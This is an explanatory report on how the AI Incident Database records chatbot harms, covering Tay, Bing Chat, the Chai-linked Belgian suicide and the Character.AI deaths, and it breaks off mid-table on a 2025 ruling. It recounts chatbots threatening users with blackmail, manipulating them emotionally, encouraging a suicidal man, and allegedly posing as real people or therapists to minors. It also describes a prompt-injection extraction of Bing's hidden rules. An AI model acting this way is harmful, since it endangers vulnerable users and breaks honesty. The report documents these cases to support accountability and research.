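# Chatbot and companion-app harms in the AI Incident Database

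## How the database records a chatbot harm, with Microsoft's Tay as the example

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public online catalogue of harms that people have attributed to artificial intelligence. Each entry covers one event and gathers the news articles, court papers and company statements about it. The entries include car crashes, wrongful arrests, faked videos and harms involving chatbots, which are programs that converse in ordinary language. One of the oldest entries is about Tay, an experimental Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages on Twitter in March 2016. Later entries involve companion apps, whose chatbots play a friend, partner or character in continuing conversation, and general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Several of these later entries record allegations that a chatbot contributed to a user's death.

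The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database with a very small staff. The database's *About* page names Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, as executive director and Daniel Atherton as lead editor, and lists no other current incident editors. Atherton has contributed 902 new incidents, compared with 93 from the next-highest named contributor. Engineers from the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the safety organisation UL Research Institutes, maintain the software.

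The collection started in 2018 as "a humble spreadsheet", according to McGregor (2026) in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at the US standards agency NIST. It opened to the public in November 2020 as a project of the Partnership on AI, a body funded by technology companies, which share its board with civil society groups. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) explained the purpose by pointing to aviation, where airlines and regulators keep a shared record of accidents and near accidents. McGregor credits this practice with part of the 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. A second model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list in computer security, which gives every known software flaw a number that everyone can use to refer to it.

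The comparison with aviation is limited across the whole catalogue because the AIID has no investigators and no access to company logs. Aviation records contain flight logs and the findings of expert investigators, while the AIID relies mostly on journalism, which brings its own biases.

The database has grown quickly from about 300 incidents in late 2022. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 1,366 for March 2026. By the end of July 2026 the incident numbers had reached 1618, and the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page now includes an Incident 1783. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) sorted the 148 numbers issued between May and July by theme and put 11 under chatbots and interpersonal, self-harm or violence risks. Atherton also warned against using such clusters to measure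 how often harms occur, since they partly reflect what the editors happened to be researching.

### From submission to entry

The database defines an AI incident as an event that implicates an AI system in alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. McGregor chose "incident" over "accident", "failure" and "malfunction" because those words leave out intentional harms.

The words "alleged" and "implicates" matter most in the definition. "Alleged" reflects the governing principle that Atherton and McGregor (2026) state in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*: the database records publicly documented allegations and does not rule on whether they are true. To decide whether an AI system is implicated, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. If it would not have, the system is implicated, even when it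 was neither the only cause nor the main one.

That question is easy for Tay, because its tweets would not exist without the bot. It is very hard to tell whether a person who died after months of conversation with a chatbot would have died without it, and more information may not settle the matter. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) points out that the answer can be unattainable, because it depends on what would have happened in a world that never existed. It also notes that developers themselves may lack the relevant records, because logs can be incomplete or lost.

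The guide has a separate rule for chatbots, under which a false or offensive reply is not an incident by itself. Editors look for something more, such as a user who relied on the reply, repeated harmful interaction, a leak of private information or psychological injury. Risks that have not yet produced an event go into a separate class called "issues". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed that class in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, after two years in which such material had accumulated in the review queue because the database had no category for it.

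Anyone can submit a link. An editor enters the source as a "report", keeping its title, author, date and text, then searches for an existing incident about the same event. If there is one, the editor attaches the new report to it, so a lawsuit over an event already in the database produces a new report rather than a second incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) identified matching reports to incidents by hand as a bottleneck and presented a search tool that ranks the likeliest matches for an editor to check.

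If the event is new, the editor applies five tests: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, actual or credible near harm, and at least one source adequate to support all this. An event that passes gets a number. The editor then writes a title and a description of roughly 500 characters, chooses a date, and fills in four fields:

- the alleged developer, who built or supplied the technology;
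- the alleged deployer, who put it to use in the setting where the harm arose;
- the harmed or nearly harmed party, usually a class of people, with a private individual's name added only where it helps;
- the implicated system, meaning the product or model itself.

One chatbot can fail thousands of people in the same way, too many cases for two editors to write up separately. McGregor and colleagues therefore defined a "variant" as a further case with the same system, the same causes and similar harms. Editors file it under the first incident of its kind, so AIID:6.1 would be the first variant of Incident 6. A variant doesn't need press coverage, so a user's own account could in principle be recorded as one.

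Editors can also attach a response, which Atherton and McGregor define as a concrete action taken because of the incident. Examples include suspending the system, an investigation, a court order or compensation. A general policy announcement counts only if the company ties it to the event.

In the last step, outside groups label incidents using taxonomies, which are fixed sets of categories that let researchers sort them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has produced two editions of a harm taxonomy. Another taxonomy, called Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), covers technical causes and marks each label as known or potential. When the database had more than 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues counted only 214 with labels from the CSET harm taxonomy and 188 with GMF labels. Krawczyk and colleagues found that the basic fields were filled in for nearly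 every record but the taxonomy labels were used inconsistently. Counts of chatbot harms based on these labels therefore cover only some of the recorded incidents, and those incidents are not a random sample.

### Incident 6, field by field

Tay's entry is Incident 6, and McGregor is its editor. The AI Incident Database's *Taybot* page of July 2026 differs from an earlier version of the entry, *Incident 6*.

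| Field | Earlier version | By July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | TayBot | Microsoft's TayBot Allegedly Posts Racist, Sexist, and Anti-Semitic Content to Twitter |
| Incident date | 24 March 2016 | 24 March 2016 |
| Reports | 28 | 28 |
| Developer and deployer | Microsoft and Taybot | Microsoft |
| Harmed party | Twitter users | X (Twitter) users |
| Implicated system | Taybot | Taybot |

Incidents originally had no titles. McGregor left them out in 2020 because accounts of an event change as facts emerge, and because companies and nonprofits in the Partnership on AI would have struggled to agree on wording. The present title is more informative than "TayBot", but its "allegedly" is odd because Microsoft admitted the tweets and apologised for them within days. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to state an admitted event directly and keep cautious words for what remains in dispute. The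 entry's description follows this advice and states the event without hedging. So "allegedly" in an AIID title doesn't reliably show how much doubt surrounds a case.

The correction to the developer field is more useful. The earlier version listed the chatbot as one of its own developers, alongside the company that made it. Under the current guide, a product belongs in the field for implicated systems.

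The entry's date is arguably a day late. It gives 24 March, but its description has Tay launching on the 23rd, and one of its taxonomies, the second CSET edition, also records the 23rd. The offensive tweets began within hours of launch, so the 23rd better fits the guide, which puts the date of the event first and the date of first harm second. Much of the press coverage appeared on the 24th. One day hardly matters here, but Paeth and colleagues list uncertain timing among the main difficulties of recording incidents, and a harm that builds up over months of private conversation has no obvious date to enter.

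The entry lists the harmed party broadly as "Twitter users", without naming anyone, and documents no particular injury. The second CSET edition classifies the harm as intangible, citing racist and misogynist content and attacks on religions. That classification is defensible for abuse broadcast to a large public. Tay is quite unlike the later entries in which the harmed party is one identifiable user.

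Of the 28 reports, 21 date from 2016. The other seven appeared later, up to 2020, and include a Wikipedia article and a round-up called "Worst Chatbot Fails". McGregor suggested in 2020 that the number of reports could serve as a proxy for public interest in an incident, and added that heavily reported incidents are typically more damaging, more sensational, or both. Tay was certainly sensational, but many of the reports retell the same day's events, so the count overstates the number of independent investigations.

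The entry lists four taxonomies: both CSET editions, GMF (though it displays no GMF labels) and a set of risk categories from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Some of the values do not match the facts of the case. The first CSET edition rates Tay's autonomy "medium", which means that the system makes a decision and a human oversees the resulting action, but Tay posted about 100 tweets a minute, too many for anyone to oversee. It also lists the system's data as "Twitter users' input", which omits the material Microsoft had trained Tay on beforehand.

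A machine assigned the MIT label, "exposure to toxic content". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a tracker that uses language models to apply these categories to AIID reports. In June 2026 the group published a pilot comparing eight such models with expert reviewers, to test whether the models classify as consistently as people do. Two human annotators assign the CSET labels independently, and the labels are then peer reviewed, but mistakes still happen, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page.

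The toxicity label is plainly right for Tay, but two of the other machine-assigned values are more troublesome. The form allows only one main cause, which is given as "AI", and the intent is given as "unintentional". Yet the public argument was over whether to blame Microsoft or the hostile users, who acted deliberately, and neither side blamed the AI.

### What happened to Tay

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. They designed it to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 and gave it the slang of a teenage girl. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers trained it on anonymised public data and lines written by professional comedians. After launch, it was supposed to pick up patterns from its conversations and use them in later ones. Fortune (2016) reported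 at the launch that Tay would also record its chats to tailor its speech to individuals.

In its first hours, Tay tweeted banter and weak jokes. Then someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to the account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynist and antisemitic language. According to IEEE Spectrum, this language reached Tay's public feed in two ways. Users could make Tay repeat whatever they typed with its "repeat after me" function. Tay also absorbed some of the language and later produced it without being told to. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, for example, Tay gave an answer about Hitler. Other tweets denied the Holocaust and abused women. Tay sent more than 95,000 tweets within 16 hours, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

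On Friday 25 March, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, published an apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (Microsoft, 2016), which the AIID files as the company's response. Lee wrote that Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent. Tay returned five days later. Meyer (2016) reported in *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* that the bot got stuck in a loop, telling itself and other accounts several times a second that they were too fast and should rest. Its posts filled the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft made the profile private and said that it had put Tay back online by accident during testing.

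The second failure was a lapse in release control, unrelated to trolls. It had a different mechanism and caused a different kind of nuisance, yet the AIID files coverage of it under Incident 6. Someone who read only the incident's title and description would not learn about the second failure.

### Who was to blame

Microsoft first blamed users. A spokesperson told eWeek that Tay's behaviour came from "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). A day later, Lee's post again described a coordinated attack, but also took full responsibility on Microsoft's behalf. Lee wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Nobody seriously disputes that trolls set out to corrupt the bot or that Microsoft failed to stop them. The remaining disagreement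 is over whether the company could have foreseen the attack before it released Tay.

Lee argued that Microsoft had made a serious attempt to prevent misuse. The team had built filters, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot under various conditions. It also had earlier experience with XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot with some 40 million users in China. Lee also argued that no developer can predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, so developers must work with many people, "often in public forums", and enter each forum with caution.

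XiaoIce was a weak precedent for Tay. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, observed that XiaoIce had learned its language on a heavily censored web, where the authorities would probably have shut down anyone trying what the trolls did to Tay. Its good record there was therefore little evidence of how a similar bot would fare on Twitter. Motherboard similarly complained that Microsoft seemed to have missed how often Twitter is a hub for abuse.

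Zoë Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of online harassment, argued that the outcome was predictable because a bot that learns to talk on an abusive platform will learn abuse. Quinn added that any team not asking "how could this be used to hurt someone" during design had already failed. *Tay*, an essay on a Harvard website, suggested that a different persona, presented as a way to advance AI research rather than as entertainment, might have drawn a smaller and less destructive crowd. That is speculation, but Microsoft did choose how to present Tay before any trolls arrived.

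Lee and Quinn had different tests in mind. Lee described stress tests meant "to make interacting with Tay a positive experience", which suggests a concern with how the bot treats people who want to talk to it. Quinn's question implies a need for hostile testers, working in conditions like those on the actual platform.

The critics have a much stronger case on the "repeat after me" function. A single tester could have found the problem in a minute, before release, by typing a slur after the command and watching the bot repeat it. Lee's argument is more convincing for the learned remarks, which depended on a volume of hostile conversation that is harder to stage in a laboratory. It is unknown how much of the damage came from each route. IEEE Spectrum does not divide the 95,000 tweets between the two, and Lee never said what the oversight was, a gap that Vanian noticed at the time. A page of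 the AI Incident Database on company responses criticises a Facebook statement for leaving out how the company would prevent a recurrence. Lee's post is open to much the same criticism because it promises work on "the specific vulnerability" without naming it.

Microsoft's response was narrower than either side's prescription. Later in 2016 it released a successor, Zo, designed to shut down talk of politics, religion and other contentious subjects. If a user persisted, Zo left the conversation. It ran until 2019. Avoiding these topics dealt with the embarrassment of 2016, but some reviewers disliked the result, and one headline among the reports on Incident 6 calls the politically correct bot "even worse" than the racist one. The remedy was also meant for a bot that strangers could teach to be offensive, and Microsoft's next public failure, Bing Chat in 2023, was a different kind of problem.

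## Two cases from early 2023: Bing Chat's threats and a death linked to the Chai app

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat, an OpenAI-powered chatbot in its Bing search engine. Bing Chat sometimes gave hostile replies to people who had asked it ordinary questions, whereas trolls had supplied much of Tay's abuse. Seven weeks after the preview opened, a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot on Chai, a companion app from a small Californian company. The AIID lists Bing Chat's threats as incident 503 and the death as incident 505.

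### Bing Chat and the Sydney persona

Microsoft controlled Bing Chat partly through hidden instructions in plain English, which the model received before the user's first message. The model processed these instructions and the user's messages as one continuous text, so a user could sometimes word a message so that the model treated it as a new instruction and revealed the old ones. This technique is called prompt injection.

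An early tester, Kevin Liu, extracted the instructions this way within two days of the launch, and the programmer Willison (2023) posted some of them on 9 February. They named the chat mode Sydney, required it to introduce itself as Bing and forbade it to disclose the alias. It was to refuse requests for the rules because they were "confidential and permanent". According to the technology site BGR, Microsoft confirmed that the rules were genuine and that Sydney was an internal code name for an earlier chat project. The lines Willison posted contain no instruction to be emotional or combative, so they do not explain the character that users soon came to know as Sydney.

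Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, also obtained what appeared to be the rules and posted a screenshot on Twitter. Five days later he asked Bing Chat what it knew about him. According to Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* (2023), the reply listed his public details correctly and praised his talent, then called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". In another line, which von Hagen quoted on Twitter, the chatbot said its rules were more important than not harming him. One fairly mundane explanation is that Bing Chat, which could search the web while composing an answer, searched for von Hagen's name and found his own posts about the leak. The model would then have had both those posts and an instruction that the rules were confidential.

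Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, recorded a more menacing exchange, in which the chatbot told him that it could blackmail, hack, expose and "ruin" him. The message then vanished from the screen, which suggests that an automatic check ran on the text too late to stop Lazar from reading it. Neither man reported that Bing Chat had carried out a threat. Von Hagen told Time that he did not feel at risk, because the tool could do so little, though he was "scared in the long term" about more capable systems.

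Bing Chat also told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him, and insisted that his marriage was unhappy. Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* describes a user who asked where to see the latest *Avatar* film. The chatbot replied that the film had not come out yet because the year was still 2022, and called the user "unreasonable and stubborn" for disagreeing.

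Microsoft attributed the trouble mainly to long conversations. It wrote in a blog post of 15 February, *The new Bing & Edge*, that sessions of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or provoke replies outside its "designed tone". It explained that a long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone. Microsoft also admitted that it had not fully foreseen people using the chatbot for social entertainment.

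This explanation was incomplete. Long sessions may well have made defensive or hostile replies more common, but such replies also occurred without them. An Associated Press story, carried in Arab News as *Is Bing too belligerent?*, reported defensive replies after only a handful of questions about Bing's past mistakes. By Time's account, von Hagen's exchange also turned hostile when he asked a simple question about himself.

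Later that week, in a second post also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft (2023) limited users to five turns a session and 50 a day. A turn was one question and one reply. After the fifth, the user had to clear the conversation and start a new topic, so that the earlier text no longer influenced the model. Microsoft reported that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It did not give the share that went past 15 questions, the threshold in its own explanation, so the 1% figure does not show how many users the problem could have reached.

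The cap was blunt but sensible, since it stopped sessions at a third of the length that Microsoft had blamed. It was less able to prevent hostility that appeared after a few questions. Bing Chat also started ending conversations when users asked about its feelings or Sydney, much as Tay's successor Zo had done with politics. Microsoft soon raised the session limit to six turns and said it planned to raise it further.

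### The warning from India

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that problems like these "would be impossible to discover in the lab", but Microsoft had already been testing outside the lab. *You are irrelevant and doomed* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint that Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. Gupta wrote that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had become rude after being compared with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot allegedly answered that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed".

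Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, although they closely resemble the ones from February. If they are authentic, Microsoft had a description of the fault on its own website eleven weeks before the launch. The employee who answered Gupta apparently did not understand what the complaint was about, so it may never have reached the Bing team. Willison (2023) later linked to an archived copy of the thread, which is still available although the forum is gone.

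Microsoft said that it had tested Sydney in India since late 2020 with "earlier models". Semafor criticised the company for not disclosing those tests at first. Roose (2024) reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced unreleased model, on Bing users in India in 2022 without approval from a safety board that the two companies shared. Kokotajlo said that the board learned of the trial from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and that it did nothing to stop the wider release. Microsoft denied that the trial had used any OpenAI model, but reversed itself after publication and confirmed a small test. It said that the board had approved the tests afterwards.

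No public evidence shows that Gupta was talking to that version, but other accounts suggest that the complaint was not the only warning. Madhyamam, summarising a New Yorker investigation, reports that OpenAI had advised against the Indian test. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" replies if it put the early model into Bing. Scott may be right that a laboratory would have missed the problem, but the more serious criticism is that Microsoft launched Bing Chat even though people outside the laboratory appear to have found it.

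### One launch, four entries

Khoa Lam, then an editor at the AI Incident Database, divided the Bing episode among several incidents. The entry on false answers, *ChatGPT-Powered Bing Reportedly Had Problems with Factual Accuracy on Some Controversial Topics*, is Incident 468. Incident 477, *Bing Chat Tentatively Hallucinated in Extended Conversations with Users*, covers invented facts and displays of emotion in long sessions. Incident 503, *Bing AI Search Tool Reportedly Declared Threats against Users*, covers the threats.

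| | Incident 468 | Incident 477 | Incident 503 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Accuracy | Long conversations | Threats |
| Date (2023) | 7 February | 14 February | 14 February |
| Reports | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Deployer | Microsoft | Blank | Microsoft |
| Harmed party | Bing users | Microsoft | Microsoft, OpenAI, von Hagen, Lazar, Bing Chat users |
| MIT label | False or misleading information | Overreliance and unsafe use | Exposure to toxic content |

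A fourth entry, Incident 473, *Bing Chat's Initial Prompts Revealed by Early Testers Through Prompt Injection*, covers the leaked instructions. The AI Incident Database dates it 8 February and lists one report under it.

Some of this division is defensible, because a wrong answer about a film, a threat of blackmail and a leak of instructions are different harms. Separating 477 from 503 is much harder to defend, since both concern the same persona on the same date and contain the same Washington Post article about von Hagen. Some reports also don't fit the heading they are filed under. Incident 468 is nominally about accuracy, but two of its five reports carry headlines about Bing berating or manipulating people, and a third is about the five-reply limit.

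Even more oddly, Incident 477 lists only Microsoft, which released the chatbot, as harmed, although its reports describe unsettling conversations between the chatbot and members of the public. Microsoft was embarrassed, but so is almost any company whose chatbot makes the news. The deployer field is blank, so an editor may have entered Microsoft in the wrong field. Incident 473 also leaves the deployer field blank and lists Microsoft as harmed, but that makes more sense because the leak exposed the company's confidential text.

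These choices affect anyone who uses the database to count or compare incidents. It lists four incidents from Bing Chat's first weeks but only one for Tay's two separate failures. Microsoft's post about the session limits appears as a company response only under Incident 477, so a reader who looks up the threats under Incident 503 will not find a recorded response.

### The death linked to Chai

The Belgian case became public on 28 March 2023, when La Libre published *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), an interview with the man's widow. The newspaper called the couple Pierre and Claire to protect their two young children. Pierre was a health researcher in his thirties. About two years before his death, he set aside a doctorate, began to read obsessively about climate change and withdrew from his family. He came to believe that only technology and artificial intelligence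 could avert disaster, and became very religious.

For the last six weeks of his life, Pierre talked constantly to a chatbot called Eliza. Claire compared it to a drug he took morning and evening. She learned what the conversations contained only after his death, when the family found them on his computer and phone. She gave La Libre access to them.

According to the newspaper, Eliza almost always agreed with Pierre's reasoning. When he worried about what would happen to his wife and children, the chatbot told him that they were dead. It also told him that he loved it more than Claire and that he would live with it in paradise. Pierre proposed sacrificing himself if Eliza would look after the planet and save humanity. In the final exchange, the chatbot asked why he had not acted sooner and whether he still wanted to join it, and he said he did. The chatbot did not direct him to any help.

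Mieke De Ketelaere, an AI expert who had put the family in touch with La Libre, suspected that people had influenced the replies. She saw casual phrases such as "Work sucks" as a sign that someone was having fun with Pierre through the chatbot (Lovens, 2023, *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*). That is weak evidence, because language models learn such phrases from human conversation. De Ketelaere had also found that the platform's rules stopped developers from typing replies live, but developers could import passages of human dialogue and give a bot traits such as jealousy. It is unclear who designed the Eliza that Pierre used, since the app had a default bot of that name and several made by users.

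### The press tests and Chai's response

Two news organisations tested the app. For De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023), journalists created a chatbot named Shirley and posed as a depressed user. Shirley tried a few times to cheer them up, but moments later encouraged suicide. The app raised no alarm and offered no contact for a support service, although most social networks already did so.

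Late in the week before La Libre's story, De Standaard sent a screenshot of such a reply to Thomas Rialan, a co-founder of Chai Research. Rialan answered that the bots were "meant to be friends" and that the company had never intended harm. A few days later he sent back a screenshot to show that, since Monday, the app had displayed a message pointing users to help when they mentioned suicide. The other co-founder, William Beauchamp, told Vice (*He Would Still Be Here*, 2023) that staff had worked "around the clock" on the feature from the moment they heard of the death. But Vice found that the app still gave dangerous information when a tester explicitly asked for help to die.

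The tests showed that the app could encourage suicide and lacked a basic safeguard. They do not establish what Eliza wrote to Pierre, because De Standaard used its own bot and its reporter steered the conversation by asking for suggestions. The company added a safeguard within days, when the app already had 5 million users by Beauchamp's count. It had only a handful of employees, which suggests that neither cost nor difficulty had prevented it from adding one earlier.

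Mathieu Michel, Belgium's secretary of state for digitalisation, spoke to the family and called the death "a serious precedent". Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven* (2023) quotes Michel as saying that the authorities must identify who was responsible and that publishers could not use technology to escape their obligations. Michel had also set up a working group to propose changes to the European Union's AI Act, then in draft.

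### Would he still be alive?

Claire told La Libre that her husband would still be alive if not for Eliza. Pierre's psychiatrist, whom he saw occasionally, agreed. Their opinion deserves weight because both knew him. The timing also fits, since he had lived with severe anxiety for about two years and died after six weeks of talking to the chatbot.

The logs give good support to the more limited claim that the chatbot affirmed a distressed man's beliefs, presented itself as a rival to his wife and carried on when he talked of dying. In the last exchange, it asked him why he had not yet acted. Such a question can easily encourage a suicidal person, so the chatbot arguably did more than fail to dissuade him. Pierre also told it that he had been suicidal once before, after receiving what he took to be a sign from it, so the chatbot had become part of his thinking about death.

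The chat logs cannot show what Pierre would have done without the app. His isolation, his despair about the climate and his faith in AI all came before Eliza. A year before his death, Claire had urged him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit or treat him. His dependence on the chatbot may have deepened the crisis, been another symptom of it, or quite possibly both. La Libre published only extracts from six weeks of conversation, chosen by journalists who already knew that he had died. Claire's belief is plausible, but the published evidence cannot confirm it.

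Incident 505, the AI Incident Database's *Man Reportedly Committed Suicide Following Conversation with Chai Chatbot*, is worded less carefully. Its description attaches "reportedly" to the suicide, which nobody disputed, but states as fact that the chatbot "encouraged the man to commit suicide to improve the health of the planet". In La Libre's account, the offer to die for the planet came from Pierre. De Standaard wrote that the chatbot seemed to encourage him in it, and Belga wrote only that it did not try to dissuade him. The database's wording is stronger than either, and it describes six weeks of exchanges as "a conversation".

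The incident date is also wrong. The entry gives 27 March, one day before La Libre published its interview. Claire would not disclose when her husband died, but Belga placed the death a few weeks before the story.

The first report under the entry, The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023), adds another error by naming OpenAI's product in its headline. The article itself correctly names GPT-J, an open-source model from the research group EleutherAI that Chai had adapted. La Libre's introduction had referred to "ChatGPT technology", and Michel's comments also mentioned ChatGPT. The AIID's fields are more accurate than the headline because they list Chai as developer and deployer.

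### Comparing Incidents 503 and 505

Report counts do not measure severity. Incidents 503 and 505 have seven reports each, though 503 concerns threatening text that alarmed its readers and 505 concerns a death. Tay, with no identified victim, has four times as many reports as the Belgian death. As with Tay, the counts are also a poor guide to the amount of independent evidence. Two of the reports in 503 are tweets by von Hagen and Lazar, and much of the other Bing coverage is filed under 468 and 477. Most of the articles in 505 retell a single interview, to which De Standaard and Vice added their own tests.

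The machine-assigned MIT labels separate the two cases in a way that could mislead a researcher. Bing's threats come under "exposure to toxic content" and the Chai death under "overreliance and unsafe use". Pierre did rely heavily on the chatbot, but the reliance label draws attention to his conduct, when the chatbot's replies were themselves dangerous. A researcher searching for toxic output would miss those replies. The reliance label also covers Incident 477, which concerns Bing's displays of emotion in long chats, and so groups that incident with a man's death.

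Both entries also mark the harm as "unintentional", which is fair in that neither company wanted its chatbot to threaten or endanger anyone. But the intent field cannot record that Pierre's attachment to Eliza was the kind of bond Chai's product was designed to create. Microsoft regarded Bing Chat's emotional outbursts as a fault and cut conversations to five turns, while Chai wanted emotional conversation. Rialan told Vice that "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was the company's own work, and the app allowed 70 free messages a day while pressing users to subscribe for €14 a month.

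## The Character.AI deaths and lawsuits

Character.AI offered the same kind of emotional conversation as Chai, and many of its users were children. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on AI at Google, launched it in 2021. Users message bots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, or create their own. The bots often add gestures and facial expressions to their replies, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

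Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023, just after the Chai death became public. He died by suicide on 28 February 2024. On 22 October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, and its two founders, as well as Google and its parent company, Alphabet. The AI Incident Database covers the death in Incident 826, which has 38 reports, ten more than its entry on Tay.

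One report excerpts Garcia's complaint and links to the full text. Most of the others are news stories from 2024 that retell the complaint. One headline wrongly calls Character.AI "Google-owned".

The timeline in Atherton's notes on the entry runs from Sewell's first use of the app, through his mother's attempts to limit his use, to his death, the lawsuit and a settlement notice of 7 January 2026. Neither the timeline nor any of the 38 headlines mentions the only substantive ruling in the case, from May 2025, so someone relying on the entry would not learn that a judge had examined Garcia's claims before the companies settled.

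The description is more careful than the one for the Chai death, since it attributes the claim about missing safeguards to the lawsuit. It also says the bot "reportedly" encouraged harmful behaviours, but "allegedly" would be more accurate because the newspapers were mostly repeating the complaint.

### The complaint and the replies to it

In her complaint, Garcia blamed the app's design as well as particular messages. Sewell had become attached to a bot based on Daenerys Targaryen, a character in *Game of Thrones*, and Garcia alleged that this dependence was harmful and that the company profited from it. According to the complaint, Character.AI used his personal data to hold his attention and so gather more data for its models. NBC News wrote, in a report filed under the entry, that the suit alleged the bots started "abusive and sexual interactions" with him.

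Garcia also alleged that the app lacked age checks and ways to report problems. Law professor Eric Goldman's critical blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, which quotes the 2025 ruling at length, records related allegations that some bots insisted they were real people and others carried labels such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist".

Screenshots in the case show the last exchange, in which the bot told Sewell it loved him and urged him to "come home to me as soon as possible" (Payne, 2025, *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, Associated Press). The line does not mention death, and its meaning depends on earlier conversations in which, according to the lawsuit, the bot had pressed him about his suicidal thoughts. If that is right, the romantic role-play continued despite warning signs in the app's own text.

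A Character.AI spokesperson told Payne that the company cared deeply about users' safety, and pointed to protections for children and suicide-prevention resources. The company had announced those resources on the day Garcia sued, so they do not address a complaint about the app that Sewell used.

Google's spokesperson, José Castañeda, replied that Google and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that Google had not designed or managed the app or any component of it. "Entirely separate" is too strong because, as Goldman recounts, the technology began inside Google, which later licensed it back, rehired key engineers and supplied cloud computing to Character.AI. Whether these ties made Google responsible for the app was for the court to decide.

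### Related cases in the database

Two other parents sued in Texas on 9 December 2024 on behalf of their children, claiming strict liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a guide to the court dockets (Moen, 2026). A mother who had sued anonymously, probably in that case, testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that her autistic teenage son had downloaded the app in 2023, when Apple's store rated it suitable from age 12, and that it had subjected him to grooming and psychological abuse.

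*Incident 1209* in the AI Incident Database concerns Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who died by suicide on 8 November 2023. She had talked daily for about three months with a Character.AI bot called Hero, and her parents later recovered 300 pages of transcripts. Their lawsuit alleges that the bot fostered dependence and failed to intervene effectively when she expressed suicidal intent. Juliana died almost four months before Sewell, but her case became public much later. Her entry has one report, compared with 38 for his, which suggests that the press was drawn to the first lawsuit of its kind.

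Incident 1209 also has errors like those in other entries. It lists the Hero chatbot as one of its own developers, a mistake that editors had corrected in Tay's entry. It includes the "general public" among the harmed parties, whereas Incident 826 lists only Sewell. It dates the parents' lawsuit to 16 September 2025, a day after the docket date that Moen gives.

Incident 951 covers Character.AI bots posing as therapists. Garcia's complaint contains a similar allegation, so a researcher who adds up the entries could count some conduct twice.

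Juliana's death is better filed under its own number than as a variant of Incident 826. The two children used different bots, their families hold different evidence, and a variant could easily have made her death seem secondary to his. The variant rule would arguably have allowed an editor to file the deaths together, since the system and the alleged causes are the same.

Because the entries have separate numbers, links between them matter more, but the database links them poorly. Editors linked the page for Incident 826 to only one related incident, about an 11-year-old whom Character.AI bots reportedly exposed to sexual, violent and self-harm content. They did not link it to Juliana's death, the Texas suit or the therapist bots, and Juliana's page has no editor-chosen links. Both pages also list incidents suggested by automatic text comparison, but these are useless here. The suggestions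 for Sewell's death include a security robot that ran over a child in a shopping centre, and those for Juliana's include a scheduling program at Starbucks.

### The ruling of May 2025

The defendants asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case before hearing any evidence. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law would then provide a remedy. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida, let nearly all the claims continue. The table lists the main claims, with the reasons that Goldman quotes or summarises from the order.

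| Claim | Result | Judge's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Continues | The app is a product where the alleged defect lies in its design |
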